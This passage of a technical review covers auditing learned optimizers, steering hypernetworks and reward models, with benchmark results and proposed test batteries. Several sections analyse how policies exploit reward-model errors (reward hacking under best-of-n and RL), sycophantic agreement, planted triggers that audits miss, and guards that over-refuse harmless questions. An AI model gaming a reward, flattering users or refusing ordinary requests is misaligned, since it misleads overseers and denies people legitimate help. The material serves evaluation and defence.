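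That average leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores, which makes it stable but could hide the failures an auditor is looking for. Moudgil and colleagues therefore also report a measure that counts only shortfalls against Adam, and for Celo it was close to zero. The test runs lasted 2,000 steps, no longer than the longest meta-training runs, so Celo's behavior on longer runs remains untested. The main comparison with VeLO used a smaller copy of VeLO, retrained on the same four tasks. It shows that Celo has the better design for a small budget, but not whether Celo could beat the original VeLO.

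For Celo2, Moudgil and colleagues kept the four tiny tasks, cut meta-training to 4.5 GPU-hours and tested on much larger models and longer runs. Celo2 trained a GPT-3-style language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than its meta-training tasks, and reached a lower loss than tuned AdamW (a common variant of Adam) or the original VeLO. On ImageNet it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times its longest meta-training run, and reached VeLO's final loss in about half the steps, although only VeLO's meta-training had included ImageNet and the same type of network. However, the researchers tried seven learning rates for Celo2 on each test task, while VeLO ran in its self-tuning mode.

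Much of the improvement came from limiting what the network controls. A suitable step size depends heavily on the task, and Celo2, unlike VeLO, rescales the network's output and lets the user set the step size. When Moudgil and colleagues removed the rescaling from a simpler version of Celo2, the validation loss of a 30-million-parameter language model rose from 3.81 to 3.96. Adding the rescaling only after meta-training didn't help (the loss was 3.99), so the network has to be meta-trained with it. The full Celo2 also uses AdamW for biases and other one-dimensional parameters, and it applies a step from Muon, a recent hand-written optimizer, to its updates for weight matrices.

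The other large gain came from varying the tasks artificially. At the start of each inner run, the developers draw a random number τ between 0.001 and 1,000. They divide the target's starting weights by τ, then multiply the weights by τ whenever the target uses them. The target's initial output stays the same, but its gradients are multiplied by τ, so the optimizer trains on gradients of very different sizes. Without this step, the loss in the same language-model test was 4.42.

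Huang and colleagues addressed the shortage of meta-training on late steps. Their method saves the target's state when a run reaches its lowest loss, just before the loss stalls or diverges, and often starts the next run from there. This made meta-training unstable, so at first they also trained the optimizer to imitate a hand-written one, then gradually phased out the imitation. Celo2 retrained this way beat AdamW on every task they tried, and it beat Muon on language models with 30 and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon still had the lowest loss. On image tasks, the learned optimizers overfit under the data settings that suited AdamW, a problem that an auditor checking only the training loss would have missed. They needed stronger augmentation (random alteration of the training images).

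*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (Choi, Maulana and Jung, 2026) reports the largest jump in run length. Its optimizer is a network with about 37,000 parameters that learned from runs of 160 steps. The network only chooses how to weight averages of past gradients and multiplies the result by a factor below 2, so its update directions always come from those gradients. When used to train a small BERT language model for 100,000 steps, it finished with a validation loss of 3.46, against 3.81 for Adam.

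However, Adam ran at its default settings in that comparison, and it also updated the embeddings and output layer in the learned optimizer's runs. When the learned optimizer updated every parameter, it did worse than Adam on both language models, scoring 3.89 against 3.82 on BERT and 4.30 against 4.27 on a small GPT (lower is better). An image classifier trained entirely with the learned optimizer reached 31.7% accuracy, compared with 28.0% with Adam, but plain gradient descent with momentum reached 31.2%.

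| Optimizer | Meta-training compute | Longest meta-training run | Longest test run reported | Largest language model tested | Main baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeLO (2022) | 4,000 TPU-months | 200,000 steps | Over 200,000 steps | 8 billion parameters (fell behind) | Tuned Adam and others |
| Celo (2025) | 24 GPU-hours | 2,000 steps | 2,000 steps | Small recurrent network | 15 tuned hand-written optimizers |
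| Celo2 (2026) | 4.5 GPU-hours | 2,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 1.3 billion parameters | Tuned AdamW and Muon, VeLO |
| Choi and colleagues (2026) | 0.87 GPU-hours | 160 steps | 100,000 steps | Two layers, width 128 | Adam and gradient descent at default settings |

Learned optimizers now generalize much better than VeLO did, and training them takes a tiny fraction of the compute. But the evidence covers only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters, which is smaller than either of the Gemma models that HyperSteer steers. At that size, a good hand-written optimizer still matches or beats them.

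### Reading the update rule

An optimizer is easier to read than most neural networks because many optimizers apply the same small rule to every weight separately. Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, trained recurrent networks as optimizers for four small problems, from linear regression to classifying handwritten digits. Each network received only the gradient g of one weight x and kept an internal state h:

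h_new = F(h, g)

Δx = w · h_new

Here w is a learned vector that converts the state into a step. One can hold the state h fixed, vary the gradient g, and plot the resulting step. For plain gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. The learned optimizers' curves flattened out for large gradients, which amounts to gradient clipping, a standard way to prevent oversized steps. In two of the four optimizers, the slope followed a schedule as the run went on, even with the gradient held at zero. A series of large gradients made the slope shallower, so the learning rate adapted to the gradients.

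To find momentum, Maheswaranathan and colleagues looked for states that F leaves unchanged when the gradient is zero. Near such a state, F is approximately linear and splits into independent components, each of which follows

v_new = β·v + α·g + constant

Apart from the constant, this is the textbook momentum rule. In one optimizer for linear regression, the α and β of a single component almost exactly matched the best hand-tuned values. Running that component alone reproduced the whole optimizer's behavior nearly perfectly, which is much stronger evidence than a resemblance between curves.

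In the optimizer for handwritten digits, very large gradients produced smaller steps than moderately large ones. This happened in several optimizers trained from different random seeds, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues could not say what purpose it served, if any. They also caution that some of their findings are correlations and that they do not fully understand how the mechanisms fit together.

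Symbolic distillation goes further and replaces the network with a formula. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Symbolic Learning to Optimize*, recorded a learned optimizer's inputs and outputs during training runs. A search program then evolved formulas to fit the records, balancing accuracy against simplicity. One result was

Δx_t = 0.013 · e^(−0.835·asinh(t)) · ( erfc( sinh(g_t) + Σ_i c_i·tanh(g_{t−i}) ) − 1 )

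where the sum covers the latest 20 gradients. The exponential factor shrinks the steps over time, and the sum works like momentum. The function erfc always lies between 0 and 2, so the last factor lies between −1 and 1, and no step can exceed 0.013 whatever the gradients are. No number of test runs could establish such a limit.

However, the limit applies to the formula and may not apply to the network it came from. Zheng and colleagues tested their method on rules they already knew. One rule contained the term e^g, where g is the gradient from four steps earlier, and the search replaced it with roughly 1 + g. The whole recovered formula still accounted for 98% of the variation in the outputs. The two expressions nearly agree when g is close to zero, but at g = 5 the first is about 148 and the second is 6. A good fit on ordinary runs is therefore weak evidence of how the network handles an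 extreme gradient, and the formula would not reflect a trigger that never came up in those runs.

A reading can therefore rule out some faults, but only over the range it covers. With the state frozen, a plotted curve can show that no gradient in its range produces an oversized step. The curve doesn't cover other states, and there are too many of them to plot.

A developer can get a firmer guarantee by running the formula in place of the network. Anything hidden in the network then matters only if the formula has copied it, in which case the developer can read it in the formula. When Zheng and colleagues made this replacement and further tuned one formula on a large image classifier, it trained that classifier to 95.4% accuracy, about the same as the best setting of ordinary gradient descent (95.3%). In an earlier comparison without this tuning, one formula did worse than its network, with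 an average loss of 0.33 compared with 0.19, although both varied widely between runs.

### Changing one thing at a time

An auditor who can't read a learned optimizer's update rule can still find out where it stops working. The auditor starts with a task like those in meta-training, on which the optimizer does well, and runs a tuned hand-written optimizer beside it. The auditor then keeps increasing one factor, say by doubling it, while holding the rest fixed, until the learned optimizer falls behind or diverges, and then returns to the starting task to test the next factor. Metz and colleagues' own account of VeLO's failures comes close to this method, and it predicted VeLO's later troubles better than the headline results did.

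VeLO matched or beat a heavily tuned Adam on the smallest type of image model tested, but fell behind on versions with about 300 and 650 million parameters. The data and model family stayed the same, so size is the likely cause. VeLO also trained an 8-billion-parameter language model badly, but that result is harder to interpret because it comes from a single run and the baseline used a batch a quarter the size.

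On a graph network that predicts properties of materials, VeLO did far better than the tuned baseline in runs of up to about 150,000 steps. In runs of 200,000 steps or more, it did worse than the baseline and worse than in its own shorter runs. An auditor who had stopped at 100,000 steps would have seen no sign of the problem. Long tests take a lot of compute, but an auditor could start some tests from a state saved late in a run, as Huang and colleagues did.

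VeLO's meta-training runs all started from random weights. When VeLO took over a model that another optimizer had partly trained, the loss jumped at once. This matters in practice because developers often fine-tune existing models.

VeLO trained several unfamiliar architectures well, including some image models left out of its meta-training. It did badly at reinforcement learning, where the data changes as the target model learns. In one setup, a simulated four-legged robot learned only to stand still. Celo2, a later learned optimizer, matched AdamW on reinforcement learning in Atari games.

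The auditor should also vary anything the user has to declare, such as the number of training steps for VeLO, and record validation loss as well as training loss. Testing factors one at a time can miss a failure that requires two of them together, so it makes sense to combine the factors that came closest to causing a failure. This method is meant to find misgeneralization and may miss a planted trigger, which need not lie anywhere along these scales.

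### What carries over to steering

The same procedure works for a steering controller, with different factors. A controller like HyperSteer is built for one target model and one layer, so model size is mostly irrelevant. The auditor can lengthen the instruction, add a second demand to it, or move the user's question to a new subject or language. Answer length takes the place of training horizon. Each steered token becomes part of the input for the next, so small errors could accumulate much as they do in an optimizer. A controller that works for answers of 100 tokens needs separate tests at 5,000. Steering strength, like VeLO's declared number of steps, may need a different value for different tasks.

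Scoring steered answers is much harder because no loss measures whether an answer followed the instruction properly. The auditor therefore needs a judge, which may also get worse as the answers get longer or stranger. The score could then fall because the judge got worse, or hold steady even though the controller is failing. Including instructions that ordinary software can check, such as writing in valid C or keeping every sentence under ten words, partly solves this problem. If the controller fails on these as answers get longer, the auditor has found a limit without relying on a judge. Success is weaker evidence, because the controller may fail sooner on instructions that software can't check, such as "be cautious".

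Celo2's rescaling could be adapted to steering by giving every steering vector a fixed length and letting the controller choose only its direction. This would rule out vectors large enough to make the target produce gibberish. But a vector of ordinary length can still point in a bad direction and make the target refer the customer with the late parcel to a doctor. Fixing the length therefore protects less here than in an optimizer, where a bad direction soon shows up in the loss.

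## How well do hypernetworks handle instructions they were not trained on?

A controller that takes written instructions will eventually receive one its developers did not anticipate. HyperSteer is one of the few steering controllers that researchers have tested on unfamiliar instructions. Sun and colleagues trained it on about 16,000 instructions, then tested it separately on 500 of those instructions with new user prompts and on 500 instructions that were absent from training.

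GPT-4o mini, which had also written the training answers, marked each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 on three points: whether it expressed what the steering instruction called for (C), whether it addressed the user's prompt (P), and whether it was fluent (F). The answer's score is the harmonic mean of the three marks:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/P + 1/F)

The highest possible score is 2. If any mark is 0, the whole score is 0, so a fluent, helpful answer that ignores the steering instruction scores 0.

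| Method | 2B model, seen | 2B model, unseen | 9B model, seen | 9B model, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, full version | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, given the user's prompt as text | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
| HyperSteer, given only the instruction | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| ReFT-r1, one trained vector per instruction | 0.509 | n/a | 0.630 | n/a |

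On instructions seen in training, the full version slightly beats a written prompt with both models. On unseen instructions, it loses 0.134 points with the smaller model and 0.157 with the larger, and falls clearly behind the prompt. A buyer who saw only the results for seen instructions would choose the wrong method for unseen ones.

The unseen instructions might simply have been harder, but the prompting scores make this unlikely. Prompting involves no training on either set, and it did slightly better on the unseen one. Subtracting that difference gives an estimate of how much HyperSteer benefits from having trained on an instruction:

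2B model: (0.742 − 0.608) − (0.731 − 0.762) = 0.165

9B model: (1.091 − 0.934) − (1.075 − 1.091) = 0.173

The larger model scored much higher overall, but its score depended just as much on whether the instruction was in its training set. Training on more instructions raises the unseen score slowly, with each doubling of their number adding roughly the same amount. A deeper controller also helps. In a small side experiment, going from 2 blocks to 20 raised the seen score by 0.026 and the unseen score by 0.074, so an auditor who tested only seen instructions would hardly notice the difference between the two controllers.

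The unseen instructions were similar in kind to the training instructions. Both sets came from short descriptions of features that a sparse autoencoder, a tool for splitting activations into interpretable parts, had found in the Gemma models. Typical examples are "references to Java interfaces and their implementations" and "proper nouns and names". These descriptions name something to put into the answer, so a controller could fit them equally well by learning "do what the instruction says" or "include whatever the instruction names". The two rules conflict on an instruction such as "do not mention prices". The measured gap between training and unseen instructions is therefore probably smaller than the gap an operator would see with instructions of a new kind.

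### What the average hides

An answer with no zero marks scores at least 1, because all three of its marks are 1 or 2. The average score therefore limits how many answers can have failed completely. If a share f of the answers avoided a zero, then

f ≤ average score ≤ 2f

With the 2B model, the average of 0.608 on unseen instructions means that at least 39% of the answers scored zero. With the 9B model, the average of 0.934 is consistent with anywhere from 7% to 53% of answers scoring zero. Nearly all the answers could be mediocre, or about half could be perfect and the rest useless. An operator would want to handle a controller very differently in these two cases, but can't distinguish them from the published average.

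The zeros can also have different causes. Among the failures that Sun and colleagues print, some answers addressed the user's prompt but ignored the steering instruction, one showed some of the steering but did not answer the user, and another neither answered the user nor followed the instruction. In the pharmacy, an assistant that ignores "be cautious" is more dangerous than one that produces nonsense, because customers will notice nonsense.

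Steering can even push an answer the wrong way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Tan and colleagues in which fixed steering vectors had a strong effect on some inputs, no effect on others, and a reversed effect on still others. When results are averaged, a strong effect on one question can cancel a reversed effect on another. An auditor should ask for the share of zero scores, the mark that caused each one, the share of reversals, and the results for the worst instructions.

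### How a text becomes an adapter

Adapter hypernetworks face the same problem of new instructions. In systems like Text-to-LoRA, as *Parametric Skills* (2026) sets out, a frozen text encoder g converts the task description s into a single vector z before the hypernetwork H writes the adapter:

z = g(s), then (A_l, B_l) = H(z) for each layer l

The hypernetwork's only information about the instruction is z, the vector the encoder produces. If the encoder gives two instructions nearly the same vector, the hypernetwork will probably generate nearly the same adapter for both, however different their meanings are.

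Doc-to-LoRA avoids this bottleneck by using the target model's activations for every token of the document. For each layer, the hypernetwork has a small set of learned queries, which draw information from those activations through cross-attention. Each query yields one row of A and one column of B, so the adapter has the same size however long the text is. For long documents, the software splits the text into chunks, generates a small adapter for each, and stacks them. This amounts to adding up their effects:

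ΔW = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + … + B_K A_K

Charakorn and colleagues hid a four-digit number in filler text and asked the adapted model for it. Although they had trained this hypernetwork on texts of at most 256 tokens, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to about 40,000 tokens, then gradually fell. But the hypernetwork processes long texts in chunks, and finding one number is easy to do that way. If a pharmacy manual gave a rule on page 2 and its exception on page 40, the hypernetwork would process them separately and might lose the connection between them. On ordinary reading questions about short texts from SQuAD, a version trained on real documents achieved 82.5% of the performance that the target model had with the text in its prompt.

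*LatentSkill* (2026) tests a hypernetwork on a task further from its training. The hypernetwork converts written procedures for AI agents, called skills, into adapters. The researchers first trained it on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, then on recorded runs of household tasks and web searches. They tested it on WebShop, a simulated online store absent from those runs. The agent scored 23.9 out of 100 with the adapter, 10.3 without it, and 6.7 with the skill in its prompt instead. So a hypernetwork can help with a new kind of task, although 23.9 is still a poor score.

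### Two controllers for safety

Some customers need a model to follow only certain safety policies, and eight policies have 2⁸ = 256 subsets. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains one hypernetwork to generate an adapter for any subset. A frozen encoder converts each policy into a vector, an attention layer combines the vectors, and a mask hides the policies that the operator has switched off. The hypernetwork then outputs one adapter, which every layer of the target model shares.

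The training data paired each harmful prompt with four answers from the target, generated with all the policies in its prompt, all but the relevant one, only the relevant one, and none. The hypernetwork then learned to reproduce each answer from the matching mask. When all policies were on, a safety classifier judged 97.6% of the 7-billion-parameter target's answers safe. The figure was 80.0% for the unadapted model, 93.6% with the policies in the prompt, and 97.0% with separate fine-tuning.

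The four training conditions cover at most 18 of the 256 subsets of policies. For the held-out test, Pathmanathan and Huang switched off pairs of policies, a combination missing from training. They used three pairs drawn from misinformation, privacy and sexual content. A judge model counted the answers whose reasoning explicitly discussed each policy. When misinformation and privacy were switched off, the count fell from 266 to 61 for misinformation and from 172 to 81 for privacy. The count for sexual content, which was left on, stayed about level (97 and 100).

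Switching off the privacy and sexual-content policies together worked less well. The sexual-content count fell by only about a third, from 97 to 66. The misinformation count should not have changed, but it rose from 266 to 359. With the 1.5-billion-parameter target, the same change lowered it from 173 to 138. The hypernetwork may not be the only cause, because removing the two policies from a written prompt also changed the misinformation count, from 226 to 143 with the larger target. Whatever the cause, an operator who switches off one policy can't assume that the others will work as before.

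The eight policy texts also never changed, so the results don't show what happens with a new policy or a reworded one. The two main measures, the safety rate and the number of policies discussed, would not reveal that a model had started refusing harmless questions, as the one trained against the Qwen team's guard did.

*HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals. Its hypernetwork takes the fine-tuned model's average activations at each layer over 50 prompts from the new task, rather than text, and outputs the weights of a small guard classifier specific to that model. The guard scores each prompt, and those it rates harmful get a refusal. The fine-tuned model's weights don't change.

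The experiment used two models, Qwen2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, each fine-tuned separately on 22 datasets. Each of three splits used 18 datasets to train the hypernetwork and the other four to test it, giving 12 held-out datasets for each model. Fine-tuning had raised the average share of harmful answers to between 19% and 31%, depending on the model and the benchmark. With the generated guards, the share was below 1% on every held-out dataset.

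LLaMA's average task accuracy fell only slightly, from 69.3% to 68.5%, and most of that loss came from two datasets. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 90.6% on AG News, where the task is to sort news articles by topic, and from 37.8% to 34.4% on Dolly, a set of general instructions. No other dataset lost more than 0.4 points. A company that classifies news would care about the 3.5-point drop on AG News, which can't be seen from the average alone.

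Aliev and colleagues also removed parts of the training, with instructive results:

| Training of the hypernetwork (LLaMA, four held-out datasets) | Average task accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.6% | 0.05% |
| Without the instruction-following datasets | 61.4% | 4.88% |
| Without the loss term for safe prompts | 48.9% | 0.0% |

In the second row, an accuracy test would show no problem even though harmful answers became about 100 times as common. In the third, a guard that blocks many ordinary questions would get a perfect score on a safety test. The second row also shows why a developer's choice of held-out data matters. Each of the three splits left out datasets one at a time from several categories, so similar datasets remained in training. Removing a whole category revealed a weakness that those splits had missed. For HyperSteer, the equivalent would be to leave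 out every instruction about a topic such as tone and then test on that topic.

All 22 datasets contained ordinary tasks, so the results concern safety lost by accident. A model that someone deliberately fine-tuned to be harmful might have quite different activations.

### Agents that rewrite their adapters repeatedly

Errors may matter more when each intervention affects the next. In *vSFT*, the agent gets up to ten attempts, and after each failure the hypernetwork turns the supervisor's comments on it into a new adapter for the next attempt.

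The danger depends on how the software applies the adapters. If θ is the agent's original weights and c_t is the text given to the hypernetwork H before attempt t, there are two options:

adding: θ_t = θ_{t−1} + H(c_t)

replacing: θ_t = θ + H(c_t)

Adding each new adapter to the previous ones keeps every past error in the weights. vSFT replaces the adapter each time, so a bad one lasts for only one attempt. Errors can still carry over through the text, because c_t includes the supervisor's recent comments. If the supervisor misdiagnoses a failure, its mistaken comment influences each new adapter until newer comments push that comment out of the queue. The supervisor also reads its earlier comments before writing the next one, so it may repeat the mistake.

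On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, the method's success rate rose from 64.7% on the first attempt to 92.7% within ten, compared with 78.8% for a method that kept the comments in the prompt. But on the first attempt, the adapted agent completed only 16.7% of the tasks that involved placing two objects in familiar rooms, while the unadapted agent, with its instructions in the prompt, completed 50.0%. The conversion into weights evidently lost something in those instructions, and later attempts made up for it.

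The researchers started from Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork, which had a success rate close to zero before they trained it further on agent tasks. A hypernetwork that stores facts from documents well may be useless at converting instructions into behavior, so an auditor shouldn't accept results from one use as evidence for another.

Measuring success within ten attempts can't show whether errors build up, because an agent stops once it succeeds and the total can only rise. The measure also requires a reliable signal of success. ALFWorld provides one automatically, but a pharmacy assistant has no such signal when it gives a wrong dose.

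A better check is to ask the agent the same unrelated questions after every rewrite. *vSFT* includes one such measurement, for an adapter generated from the ALFWorld instructions and examples before any comments. The average score on a set of long-text tasks fell from 44.3 to 38.6. Within that set, the score for looking up stored values fell from 54.6 to 12.4, while the score for English multiple choice rose from 17.8 to 64.3. This measurement shows how large the side effects can be at the start, but not whether they grow. Any growth would matter more if a developer made the changes permanent, which the researchers also tried by merging adapters from many tasks into one.

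### A test battery for written instructions

The tests below work for any controller that takes text as input. In each test, the auditor compares steered and unsteered answers to the same questions.

| Test | What the auditor changes | What a sound controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Rewords the instruction | Has nearly the same effect |
| Negation | Turns "mention prices" into "do not mention prices" | Makes prices rarer than in unsteered answers |
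| Empty instruction | Sends no instruction | Leaves the answers as they were |
| Combined instructions | Joins two instructions that work separately | Produces both effects in a coherent answer |
| Irrelevant context | Adds an unrelated sentence to the instruction or the question | Has nearly the same effect |
| Side effects | Runs standard benchmarks under unrelated instructions | Leaves refusal, honesty and ability about the same |

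Paraphrasing is easy to test and often informative. *LatentSkill*'s success rate on household tasks fell from 74.3% to 67.9% when the researchers reworded the skills. When the same skills were in the prompt instead, the rate fell only from 52.9% to 50.7%. The adapter still did better, but it was more sensitive to wording.

The handling of negation is most suspect in controllers that receive the instruction as a single vector from a text encoder. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) finds that models that match written descriptions to audio clips struggle with descriptions of what a clip should not contain. Adjusting the vectors helped one model choose among a few options but barely improved searches of the whole collection. The paper concludes that the weakness lies in how the models arrange meanings, not just in how they handle the word "no". This is only an analogy, since audio models aren't steering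 controllers. HyperSteer processes the instruction with a full language model, so it is more likely to represent the negation, but its training did little to teach it to act on negation.

An empty instruction tests whether the controller can leave the target model unchanged. HyperSteer's training instructions all called for some feature, so it was never trained to do this. The version that takes only the instruction can't even represent "no change", because it always outputs a vector of length 1, which software then scales. Compliance2LoRA's training included cases with every policy masked, where the correct result was the target's ordinary answer. Other developers could easily add such cases to their training.

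*LatentSkill* tested ways of combining two skills on 31 tasks. Using only the more relevant skill gave 21 successes, compared with 19 when both skills were written as one text and 20 when their adapters were added together. Splitting the skills into parts and including the shared parts only once gave 25. These are small numbers, but *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) finds a similar problem with fixed vectors. As more traits were combined, the vectors had less effect and the answers became less coherent, and the best strength could change with each addition. Auditors should therefore test hypernetworks with as many simultaneous instructions as operators will use.

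Irrelevant context can enter through the instruction or the user's question. Noise in the skill text lowered *LatentSkill*'s success rate by about 3 points. HyperSteer may be more sensitive to noise in the question than in the instruction. Sun and colleagues found that its cross-attention concentrates on one or a few tokens of the user's prompt, and an added sentence could change which tokens those are. They also found that its vectors for different instructions partly resemble each other, which they attribute to shared wording in the prompts.

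Yang and colleagues provide a ready-made set of benchmarks for measuring side effects. JailbreakBench covers both harmful requests that the model should refuse and harmless ones it should answer, TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats common falsehoods, and MMLU and MATH test knowledge and mathematics. Running every benchmark for every instruction is resource-intensive, so they ran the less demanding ones on all 500 of their instructions and the more demanding ones on 50. They also tried user prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The steering effect often survived the change of language, but fluency and relevance to the user's request declined more than in English, which a test for the requested feature alone would have missed.

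The auditor should run every test at the adapter strength the operator plans to use. In *LatentSkill*, the success rate on familiar household tasks was 43.6% with no adapter, 74.3% at a strength of 0.6 and 22.9% at 1.2, so doubling the strength from 0.6 made performance worse than using no adapter.

An auditor with the controller's weights can also compare the interventions directly, for example by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. For adapters, the comparison should use the product BA, since different pairs of B and A can have the same product. The result needs a baseline, because even adapters for very different skills can be similar. *LatentSkill*'s adapters for household tasks and for web search had an average similarity of 0.91. A useful baseline is the similarity between the interventions for two paraphrases. If the interventions for an instruction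 and its negation are just as similar, the controller has probably missed the negation.

### A worked example: the average passes and negation fails

In this example with invented numbers, the pharmacy's auditor tests a HyperSteer-like controller on 200 unseen instructions, with ten customer questions for each, and requires an average score of at least 1.2 out of 2. 190 of the instructions require the answer to include something, such as "mention opening hours", and the other ten forbid something, such as "do not name a brand".

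The 1,900 answers to the positive instructions average 1.40. Of the 100 answers to the negative ones, 94 contain the forbidden thing and score zero, and the other six score 10 points between them, for an average of 0.10. The overall average is

(1,900 × 1.40 + 100 × 0.10) / 2,000 = 1.335

The controller passes comfortably. It would still pass if negative instructions made up 15% of the test.

The auditor then runs the same 100 questions without steering, and only 20 answers name a brand. The controller therefore made the assistant name brands far more often when told "do not name a brand", whereas ignoring the instruction would have left the count near 20. The controller's vectors for "name a brand" and "do not name a brand" have a similarity of 0.96, about the same as the vectors for two paraphrases of "name a brand" (0.95). This suggests that the controller has learned to make the assistant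 include whatever the instruction names.

Ordinary software can search the answers for brand names, so this finding doesn't depend on a judge. The developer could add negative instructions to the training data, but the retest should then use forbidden topics that the new data doesn't contain and phrasings it doesn't use, such as "leave out" or "avoid". Otherwise, the controller could pass by learning only how to handle the words "do not".

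## How are a reward model's flaws found before a policy exploits them?

A reward model's scores are much easier to compare than steering vectors. But a policy in training tries so many answers that it can exploit errors that rarely appear in ordinary answers, so the auditor has to look for those errors.

### What preference training leaves open

In Bradley-Terry training, the gap between the scores r of two answers to a prompt x sets the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂:

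P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A lead of 1 point corresponds to a 73% chance that people prefer the answer, and a lead of 3 points to 95%. If people chose y_w and rejected y_l, the training loss for that pair is

L = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) )

The labels record which answer people preferred but not why. Suppose the pharmacy's staff always choose the more accurate answer, which is usually also the longer one. The reward model can then lower its training loss by rewarding accuracy, length or both.

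*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example from FsfairX, a public reward model. FsfairX scored two answers about why leaves change color. A long answer with bold text and an invented "autumn hormone" got −3.0312, and a short, correct one got −3.0468. By the formula above, that gap amounts to only a 50.4% preference for the wrong answer, but software that keeps the highest-scoring answer would pick it every time.

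### Why optimization finds the errors

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. Say 1 answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than all the others. Best-of-n picks a bad answer whenever at least one turns up in the sample. By the same formula as for random tests, the chance of that for n = 1,000 is

1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.63

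If a reward model misjudges 0.1% of ordinary answers, the chance that it misjudges at least one of 16 independent samples is only 1.6%. With 4,096 samples, the chance is 98%.

Reinforcement learning also depends on how large the mistake is. Developers usually add a penalty of strength β for moving away from the starting policy π₀. The ideal result of such training is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · e^( r(x, y) / β )

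If all the other answers have the same score and the bad one scores 7β higher, its share rises from 0.1% to 52%. If it scores 10β higher, its share rises to 96%.

A low average error doesn't guarantee low regret, which is the shortfall in true reward compared with the best available choice. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) cites a lower bound showing that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly as ε√n, where ε is the reward model's typical error on the starting policy's answers. Meanwhile, the reward model scores the selected answer above an ordinary one n/(n+1) of the time, so the win rate the developer measures with that model rises as n grows.

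There is also a guarantee in the other direction, with conditions. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) bounds the improvement in true reward from below. Scale the true reward and the reward model's score to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the starting policy's answers, and let ρ be their correlation there. Then

true improvement ≥ ρ · (average score under the new policy) − √(1 − ρ²) · √χ²

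where χ² measures how far the new policy has moved from the old one. For best-of-n on one prompt, χ² works out at (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). Take a very good reward model with ρ = 0.9 and scores that follow a bell curve. At n = 16, the bound guarantees an improvement of about 0.4 standard deviations. The guarantee runs out near n = 40, and at n = 100 the right-hand side is −0.8. True reward may still have improved by then, but the correlation no longer proves it. To use the bound at all, an auditor needs trustworthy quality ratings for a sample of answers, since otherwise ρ is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists the conditions under which optimizing a learned reward stays safe among the field's most important open problems.

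As optimization against a flawed reward model increases, true quality often rises before it falls. In a small model that allows exact calculation, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) found that best-of-n first raised true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then drove it toward 0.10 as n grew to 4,096. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. With a second reward model, whose largest error was on an already common answer, quality fell from the start. An audit at n = 16 can therefore catch errors on common answers but provides little evidence about a long training run.

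Some errors do harm without producing a top score. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), training can stall around a bad answer that starts out more common than the best one and has an above-average score. An auditor who reads only the highest-scoring answers would miss such an answer, although reading them is still a useful first step and takes little effort.

### Paired tests

In a paired test, the auditor changes one feature of an answer, keeps the rest the same and compares the scores. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) ran such tests on five public reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard.

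One test for length bias used grade-school math problems, where correctness is easy to check. Each problem had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A sound reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with and without the padding. The oldest of the five reward models tested, built on DeBERTa, favored padding. Several newer ones penalized it, so they sometimes ranked a concise wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length and seem to have overcorrected.

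A second test added an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not entirely sure", to the answers. When the correct answer contained it, the models picked that answer 22.6% less accurately on average. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher. The pharmacy's judge had the opposite fault of favoring "may" and "possibly", so an auditor needs to test for both.

To test for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, Fein and colleagues took questions on which the reward model already scored the correct answer highest and added a suggestion from the user to the prompt.

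| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

An auditor who tried only correct suggestions would have ranked the AllenAI model first.

Paired tests can also lead to a repair. Fein and colleagues subtracted the average activations for one version of the answers from those for the other, which gave a direction p of length 1. They then removed that direction from the reward model's final activations h:

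h′ = h − (p · h) p

Removing the kind of vector that engineers use for steering reduced reward-model biases for length, expressed doubt and answer position. With all three repairs together, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The method didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with wrong suggestions also reduced agreement with correct ones or had other drawbacks.

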